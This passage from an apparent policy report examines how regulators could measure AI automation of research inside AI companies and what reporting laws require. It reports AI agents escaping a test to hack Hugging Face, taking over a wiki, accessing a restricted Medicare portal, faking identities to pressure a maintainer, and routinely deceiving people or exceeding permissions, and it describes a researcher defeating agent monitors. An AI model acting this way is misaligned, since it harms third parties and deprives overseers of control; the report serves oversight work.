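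Five participants, almost a third of the sample, first chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic followed up with those five, and four of them then chose the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR described this as counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people who give inconvenient answers tends to push results in one direction.

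The survey's wording may have influenced answers in the same direction. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input to ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR also thought the survey used the wrong threshold. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the research direction. Progress could then speed up enormously, even though no employee would say the model could fully replace a researcher.

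When asked about their own work, however, the same 16 people reported productivity gains of between 30% and 700%, according to the marketing blog SmarterX. Their reported gains averaged 152%, which means about two and a half times as much output.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for reasons that had little to do with the survey. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and customers had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a field of research. A model kept in-house would have no record of public use, and outsiders might not have tested it either. This limits how reassuring METR's agreement is, because Anthropic's staff were by then using Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

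METR suggested fixing the survey by polling more people, using neutral wording, letting respondents give any percentage, and stating how long each had used the model. Anthropic polled a larger group of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

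Some problems would remain even with larger samples. Chan and colleagues point out that as people get used to their tools, they expect a bigger boost before they call it meaningful. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of that task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

### Controlled trials

A randomized trial can correct for people's poor sense of their own speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The result is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff today, who have better models and much more practice, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

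Such trials are becoming harder to run. Kwa notes that developers now dislike working without AI so much that METR couldn't repeat the experiment in the same way. A company could still randomize which teams get a new model first and compare the teams' progress over a few weeks. That would measure the benefit of the new model over the previous one, which is probably closer to what a regulator wants to know. Chan and colleagues also propose comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same research tasks, though they warn that recruiting enough experts is expensive.

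The choice of tasks can determine the result. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked models to suggest a better next step. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results and explained how it had chosen the moments. A reader who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model had better research judgment than the staff.

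### Permissions, review and usage logs

How much AI does and how closely people supervise it are separate matters. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies list what agents may do and what level of human approval each action needs. The list would cover actions such as changing production code, starting a training run, releasing a model or opening sensitive data. Any company that runs agents already has to make these decisions, so writing them down takes little extra work. But practice may differ from policy, for example if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

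The share of changes that a human reviews has a similar problem. If a company produces eight times as much code and its reviewers spend the same total time on it, each line gets on average an eighth as much review time, but the company can still report that people review 100% of changes. AI can also be the reviewer. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they go in, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. A regulator therefore needs to know whether "reviewed" means that a person read the change.

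Chan and colleagues would also count incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. A low count is ambiguous, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents. Rewarding developers for reporting few incidents without asking how they searched would be a mistake.

Usage logs could support many of these measures. A log entry can record which model ran, when, for whom, with what permissions and how many tokens it used. An official with a full set of logs could work out token use, or the time that agents spend unsupervised, without relying on the company's summary. Logs can also help show whether the company's declared list of models is complete, since the company would need to explain any model that appears in the logs but not on the list.

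The blog post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that companies should at least log all internal use of frontier models, analyze the logs and follow up on anything concerning. Its author had looked through public materials and feared that most internal use went unmonitored. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists after-the-fact automated monitoring of how staff use its coding agent, as well as monitoring of proposed code changes, so at least one developer was doing some of this by then.

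Keeping logs doesn't ensure that anyone reads them, as Anthropic's belated review of its old tests showed. No official could read them all. Companies use AI to sort them, and Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether each coding session succeeded. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A regulator might want people to check a sample of Claude's judgments. Logs also contain trade secrets and employees' private conversations, so officials could ask only for totals and a random sample. They could also require the company to keep the full set for a fixed period in case officials need more.

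### Which figures an official could check

Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention, or overstate it to impress customers. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written report can be held against them later. But this can happen only if somebody finds out that the report was misleading, which is more likely for some figures than for others.

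| Figure | How a company could distort it | What an official could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for internal use | Label internal work as training or testing | Cloud bills, chip purchases, customer billing |
| Tokens per employee | Change who counts as an employee | Payroll for staff numbers, logs for tokens |
| Capital share of research spending | Move costs between categories | Audited accounts and tax filings |
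| Number of researchers | Change job titles or use contractors | Payroll and contractor invoices |
| Share of code written by AI | Redefine "code" or "written by AI" | A sample from the code repository |
| Agents' permissions | Grant frequent exceptions | Settings and approval records in company systems |
| Staff survey | Choose the wording and the respondents | A repeat survey by an outside body |
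| Controlled trial | Choose favorable tasks | A plan filed before the trial |

Payroll and billing records take little extra work to use because companies already keep them for other purposes and often have to show them to auditors or tax authorities. Falsifying them would also deceive people other than the AI regulator, so the consequences of getting caught would be worse. A cloud bill shows how much computing power a company bought, but rarely what it was for. Regulators could estimate a rough upper limit on internal use by subtracting the computing power used for customers and for known training runs. A company with its own data centers has no such bill, so regulators would have to work from its chip purchases and electricity use.

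These records are most informative about money and staff numbers and least informative about oversight. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report confidentially to governments on computing power, capital share, subversion incidents, and the role of AI in major decisions, such as whether to start a training run. Only the company can supply the last two, and companies will be reluctant to share them. Combining several companies' answers into an industry total would protect their secrets, but it could also hide the company that is furthest ahead.

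Most of these measures also describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that a single human task, such as setting the research direction, might limit the pace of everything else. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. A regulator expecting them to rise steadily toward a dangerous level might therefore get very little warning.

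Records that are easy to collect can still test more important claims. Suppose a developer reports that a human expert carefully reviews every change to its training code. Payroll records show 20 people in that job, and the code repository shows 10,000 changes a week. Each reviewer would have to handle 100 changes a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. An official couldn't tell from these records which changes went unread, but would have good reason to ask the developer what its careful review involves.

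## Legal duties to report to a regulator

California's and New York's laws on internal AI use cover only the risk that it could cause a catastrophe. They don't require developers to tell officials how many tokens their staff use or how much of their code AI writes. European Union rules overlap with these laws, but it is less certain that they apply to a model that never goes on sale. US federal law has no general duty of this kind.

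### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenues, including those of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

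Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. They must also publish a report on each new model when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Letting pilot users try Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement may therefore not have required a public report, while the limited release on April 7 presumably did. Anthropic would never have to publish a report on its Model 2 if it kept the model in-house.

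Under the main duty covering internal models, a large developer must every three months send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. It can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office in writing, and it doesn't need the Office's approval.

The word "any" limits this duty. A developer must summarize the assessments it has made, but this provision doesn't require it to make one. That obligation comes indirectly from the developer's framework, which must describe how it assesses risks from internal use and which it must then follow. A developer that promised one assessment a year might have little to report in three of its four summaries. The provision also doesn't require developers to list their internal models, give the models' test scores or say when staff began using them.

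The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. The list does not include automating AI research, so a developer whose models had doubled the pace of its research would have to report this only if it came up in an assessment of one of the listed dangers.

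Amendments to an earlier draft of California's SB 53 replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Within the Office, only staff "with a specific need to know" may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law. The Office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the provision that allows this doesn't mention internal-use summaries. It is therefore unclear whether the Office could ask CAISI, the federal testing body, to help interpret one. The act also doesn't let the Office demand the full assessment behind a summary.

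Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

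The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it and must say whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Except in cases of deception, the duty applies only after serious harm has happened. The developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights if nobody got hurt, although theft was the first danger on METR's list.

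A large developer that fails to file a report, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

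### New York's RAISE Act

New York adopted most of California's text. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the official code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), so no developer had to report to New York in 2026.

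The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds, definitions and three-month summaries as SB 53. Most of the differences give the regulator more power:

- A developer that wants a different schedule for its summaries needs the agreement of New York's AI office.
- The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so.
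- The office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The statement names owners and contacts, but not models.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.
- The office may write rules that add reporting requirements.

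The rulemaking power may matter most, because the office could try to use it to require a list of internal models. The bill's examples are more modest, such as follow-up information after an incident.

RAISE covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. An internal model might be covered if even one researcher runs it from a Manhattan office, but a company with no staff in the state could argue that its internal models are not covered.

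### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is binding law, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies that sign it will comply. The most relevant duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones.

The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal use. But for general-purpose models, it refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper think a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, closes most of this gap. It says that if a company builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Staff normally use a model through software that gives it tools and access to company data, so most internal models in regular use would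 be covered. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that the exemption applies to commercial model development.

Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office a framework describing its safety processes and a detailed Model Report for each model it places on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators mainly receive the framework for models that stay in-house. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, its developer should owe a Model Report for it. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, a developer can defend not sending a Model Report for an internal model.

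Under the Code, a company must revise its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools. Signatories also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, within two to 15 days depending on the harm. The AI Office can demand further information. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

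| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who reports on internal use | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What they send | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | Framework, plus a Model Report if the model counts as on the market |
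| How often | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | Every three months, or as the office agrees | When the model or its risks change materially |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Two to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

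### The missing federal duty

An October 2023 executive order required developers to tell the US government about very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would make developers give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, far more than California receives.

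Even so, Kwon and Casper found that the bill would do little about internal models. It bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but only counts a model as deployed once it leaves the developer's custody. A company could keep a powerful model in-house for years and refuse to cooperate without breaking the ban. Officials would also have to know which companies to ask.

Under both state laws, if the federal government adopts incident reporting rules at least as strict as the state's, the state offices may let developers follow those instead. Unlike SB 53, New York's law would still require that the state receive copies of the reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

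### Filings and alleged violations

California has an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the portal but gives no figures on filings. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must publish annual reports with anonymized information about incidents. The law doesn't require these reports to include even a count of internal-use summaries.

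Two complaints about compliance have become public. In February 2026, Fortune reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described a complaint from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

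Both complaints concern released models, for which outsiders can compare what a company has published with what it promised. Outsiders can't tell whether the Office has received a confidential summary, so if a company stopped sending these summaries, probably only the Office's own staff would notice.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, support California's approach of trusting developers to manage risks while the government checks their claims. They think the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for assessment, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state's Office of Emergency Services has some AI expertise, since one of the report's co-authors now works there. Other states are also adopting the model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute,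 a think tank, compares California's and New York's laws with one that Illinois has enacted.

### Unclear scope, static criteria and reliance on the developer

Kwon and Casper's January 2026 paper identifies three weaknesses that these laws share.

One problem is unclear scope. In both states, the framework must describe how a company reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. Kwon and Casper treat extensive use as the threshold at which duties on internal use begin. But the statutes can be read as applying that threshold only to the review, because "extensively" appears only in the list of topics for the framework and the duty to send summaries has no minimum amount of use. The vagueness is a bigger problem for the review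 itself, which might never happen if use of a model grew for months without anyone deciding that it had become extensive.

The criteria are also static, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be much more capable, even though no single change seemed worth reporting. At Anthropic's recent pace, a day's progress is about 0.08 index points, which is too little to be material, but a quarter's progress would be material. The states let each company define "substantial modification", and the EU Code also relies on the company's judgment.

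Finally, officials depend on what developers tell them. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data or methods, and have no independent way to check the summaries. New York's register will identify the large developers but not their internal models. Incident reports cover failures but contain little about normal operations, which makes it harder to spot problems early.

### Proposed remedies

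Kwon and Casper suggest that duties apply to a model if the company relies on it for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This targets the right models, but regulators would again depend on the company to say which models qualify. A threshold for the total computing power a model has used for internal inference would be easier to check, but it could include a harmless model that staff use heavily and miss a dangerous one that they use rarely.

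They would also ask for test data and methods alongside the quarterly summaries, and require companies to keep auditable records of changes to their models. For penalties, they consider fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models. They concede that penalties work only if someone detects the violation.

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a reporting standard that companies could adopt without any new law. A company would write one kind of report that satisfied all three sets of rules. It would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue why that use was safe. To limit the work, the company could usually focus the report on its most capable or highest-risk internal model. Signs of danger from the company's own staff would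 mainly go to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could help someone planning misuse.

Reporting on one model would save a lot of paperwork, but choosing which one may be difficult. Anthropic could reasonably have decided from its index alone that Model 2 was not substantially more capable than Mythos 5, even though Model 2 did clearly better on the test of research ability. The standard would work better if it named the tests to use, with at least one covering AI research.

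### Release, internal use or fixed dates

Release is a natural trigger for reporting because it is easy to date and developers already write long documents for each one. But companies are in a hurry to release models, so if a report is required first, managers will press staff to finish it by launch day, even if the work is poor. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help. Tying reports to release also suggests that the danger begins at release, and it gives a company a small extra reason to keep a model in-house.

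Requiring reports when internal use begins would give regulators the earliest warning. For Mythos Preview, the report would have been due on February 24, 42 days before the announcement. But the rush could be even worse, because the company's own researchers would be waiting for the model. Lawmakers would have to decide which saved version counts and how many people must be using it. Companies would also resist describing models that competitors don't know about. An early report can be wrong too, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview showed.

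Reports due on fixed dates don't depend on a launch, so they also cover models that never go on sale. The main drawback is delay. If reports are due every 91 days, the next one will come about 45 days after a new model appears, on average. If a model spends 42 days in-house, there is a 46% chance that a reporting date falls within that period. With reports every 30 days, at least one date would always fall within it, and the average wait would be 15 days. Officials would wait even longer if each report covered only the period up to a month before its publication, as Anthropic's August report did.

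The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that reporting could become a formality unless the Office analyzes what it receives, because companies must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. That could well happen, but a statement that the risks haven't changed is still useful to a regulator, because a company that files one knowing it is false has broken the law.

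Reporting at intervals means using what a company learned about older models as evidence about newer ones. This is reasonable if safeguards have a margin, for example if they would be adequate for any model the company is likely to train in the next six months. A six-month margin had to cover about eight index points of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, but it has to cover about 15 at METR's estimate of the current pace. Without a larger margin, companies would need to report more often.

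It seems best to require full reports on fixed dates and extra reports in unusual cases. For example, a developer could have to file an extra report once a model far ahead of its public ones had been in internal use for a set period. Some delay would give staff time to prepare the report properly and make leaks about future products less likely. But lawmakers shouldn't fix the length of the delay permanently, because the same delay would leave the regulator further behind as progress speeds up.

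### Incidents that tested the rules

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told KQED, a public broadcaster, that this was "the first very big example" of AI breaking out this way. But California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is understandable, because under the law's definition a hack that injures nobody counts only if it causes enormous damage or involves a model deceiving its own developer. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

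OpenAI's agents also took over a German-language wiki. California's definition would exclude this takeover too, unless the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code might apply if the AI Office considered the takeover a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, would then have had five days to report after learning of its agents' role. But a German-language wiki is not necessarily run from the EU, and if the agents used an unreleased model, the doubts about the Act's scope would also apply.

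On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

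The deadlines for reporting an incident run from when a company discovers it. The table shows when reports would have been due if OpenAI had noticed the breach on the day it happened.

| Duty | Did it apply? | Report due by |
|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | July 3 |
| New York incident report | No, the act was not in force | June 21 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear for a research model and a breach outside the EU | June 23 |
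| California three-month summary | Only if a risk assessment covered the breach | September 18 at the latest |

If OpenAI didn't discover the breach until early September, it could have met all three incident deadlines and still not told Australia until nearly three months after the event. A company that rarely checks its logs gets more time to report. New York's rule has the same weakness, because its 72 hours begin only once the developer knows enough to suspect an incident. Lawmakers could deal with this by also requiring developers to review their agents' activity at set intervals.

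Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the Australian government also caused delays, and the news did not become public until about two weeks after OpenAI's notice. A prompt report to California might not have helped Australia. The state may pass incident reports to the US federal government, but its list of recipients includes no foreign governments, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the owner of a website its model has broken into.

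## Testing and assessment with the developer's consent

Some developers let outsiders test their unreleased models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute do this for their governments, and METR has gone further by putting staff inside Anthropic's offices. These testers learn much more than California's officials, who receive written summaries from developers and have no right to try the models themselves. However, the companies have a say in what the testers see and what they can tell others.

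### Government testers

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the agreements allow tests before release and further assessment afterward. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the models can do.

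Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This gives government testers an advantage over private ones, because the people best able to recognize a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons can't discuss it outside such settings.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced unreleased models, so at least a few federal officials knew about capabilities that the public did not. The total seems to include tests of models already on sale, but NIST gave no breakdown.

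NIST's announcement doesn't set a minimum number of days between a company handing over a model and releasing it, and it doesn't commit companies to submitting every model. A developer may choose to show CAISI a model it plans to keep in-house, but a promise of testing before release doesn't require it to. NIST also didn't explain what CAISI may publish or whether a developer can object, so state regulators can't count on seeing the results.

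Britain's institute has published some of its findings. In late 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published both reports after the models were released, so the tests gave early warning to the two governments but not to the public.

Testing can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account of a test by the British institute in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

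The European Commission also had to negotiate for access, although it enforces the AI Act. On June 1, 2026, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to access Mythos, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. That was 55 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 97 days after its staff began using the model.

If CAISI had access only to a model, it might establish that the model can run machine learning experiments without help, but it would need company records to learn how many the model was running each week. Test results also go out of date if the company keeps training the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview while staff were using it.

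### The White House review

In May 2026, the White House came close to requiring tests. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The administration abruptly withdrew a version of the order after technology leaders had gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

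The order that President Trump signed on June 2 calls for a voluntary framework. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note from the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that rules out reading the order to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework, according to a copy of the note on the legal site Mondaq.

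Under that framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) says the 30 days come before full public release, but Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do.

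The difference would have mattered for Mythos Preview. March 8 was 30 days before Anthropic's partners got the model and only 12 days after its staff did. May 10 was 30 days before the general public got Fable 5, and by then partners had been using Mythos Preview for a month.

Mandatory testing would have given officials more time but made partners wait longer for the model. If the 90 days had to end before partners could have it, and Anthropic had given it to officials on the day staff got access, the company would have had to delay its April announcement by 48 days. During that time, the maintainers of browsers and operating systems could not have used the model to find flaws in their own software.

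The order also covers only part of what regulators want to know. A model qualifies based on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which officials measure with classified benchmarks. Anthropic's Model 2 was notable for its skill at AI research, so it might not qualify. The company also never planned to release it, so there would be no release date to count back from. If officials also keep the qualifying score secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has failed to offer a model that it should have. According to NTD, the order makes government access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", so the results may not be shared widely.

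### The cryptography notice

Developers sometimes tell a government about a discovery made with AI, rather than about a model itself. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had used AI to find weaknesses and had reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

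Tests of the companies' models could easily have missed this. An examiner might learn that a model was excellent at mathematics without asking it to attack the system in which it had found a weakness. The incident rules in California and New York wouldn't have required a report either, since they mostly apply after serious harm.

The case is encouraging, but it may be a poor guide to other kinds of advance. A developer that warns a government about weak cryptography reveals few commercial secrets, and it relies on the same cryptography itself. It has far more to gain from keeping a better training method secret, and nobody outside the company needs to patch anything because of such a method.

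After the companies gave notice, the NSA asked them to pause their cryptography research and restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. A developer that expects such a request might delay reporting its next discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

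### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went beyond testing models one at a time to examine whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models in-house, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

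METR looked at whether agents had the ability to do harm, any motive to do it and the opportunity to get away with it. To measure ability, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

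To assess motive, METR studied incidents of bad behavior by AI agents, some of which companies had reported to it privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

To test whether an AI would have the opportunity to misbehave undetected, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a real agent would have planned in written reasoning that the company can read, and METR thought monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

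METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. A regulator couldn't have reached these conclusions from test scores alone, because they depend on how well companies watch their agents.

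It also depends on some things that METR had to take on trust. The case for reading agents' reasoning rested partly on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. If a company was wrong about that, monitors reading the reasoning could miss more than METR assumed.

The terms were fairly generous to the companies. METR wrote a private report for each one, and each could approve which of its non-public evidence went into the public version, according to METR's posts collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, but they could leave the exercise without any announcement. The public therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing METR's findings. A regulator would learn more from the private reports and a list of everyone METR invited.

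METR thinks that assessing a whole company at intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at its release. The drawback is delay, as the report covered February and March but came out on May 19, at least seven weeks after the period ended. At the pace METR later estimated for Anthropic, seven weeks of progress is about four index points. METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

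A later exercise shows that fixes made after a short visit may go unchecked. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A supervisor with the legal power to return could check the fixes.

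### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It did not request or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models. The records were probably more useful for this question, since testing a model would not show how quickly its developer is improving.

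METR published its assessment on November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The best-documented evidence was the 1.9-fold speedup on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Brinsa explains that the speedup's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval.

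When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A regulator choosing between these explanations would want similar data from a second company, which METR didn't have for this assessment. Anthropic's progress may also have been slow for a period before late 2025, making the improvement since then look larger.

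METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas.

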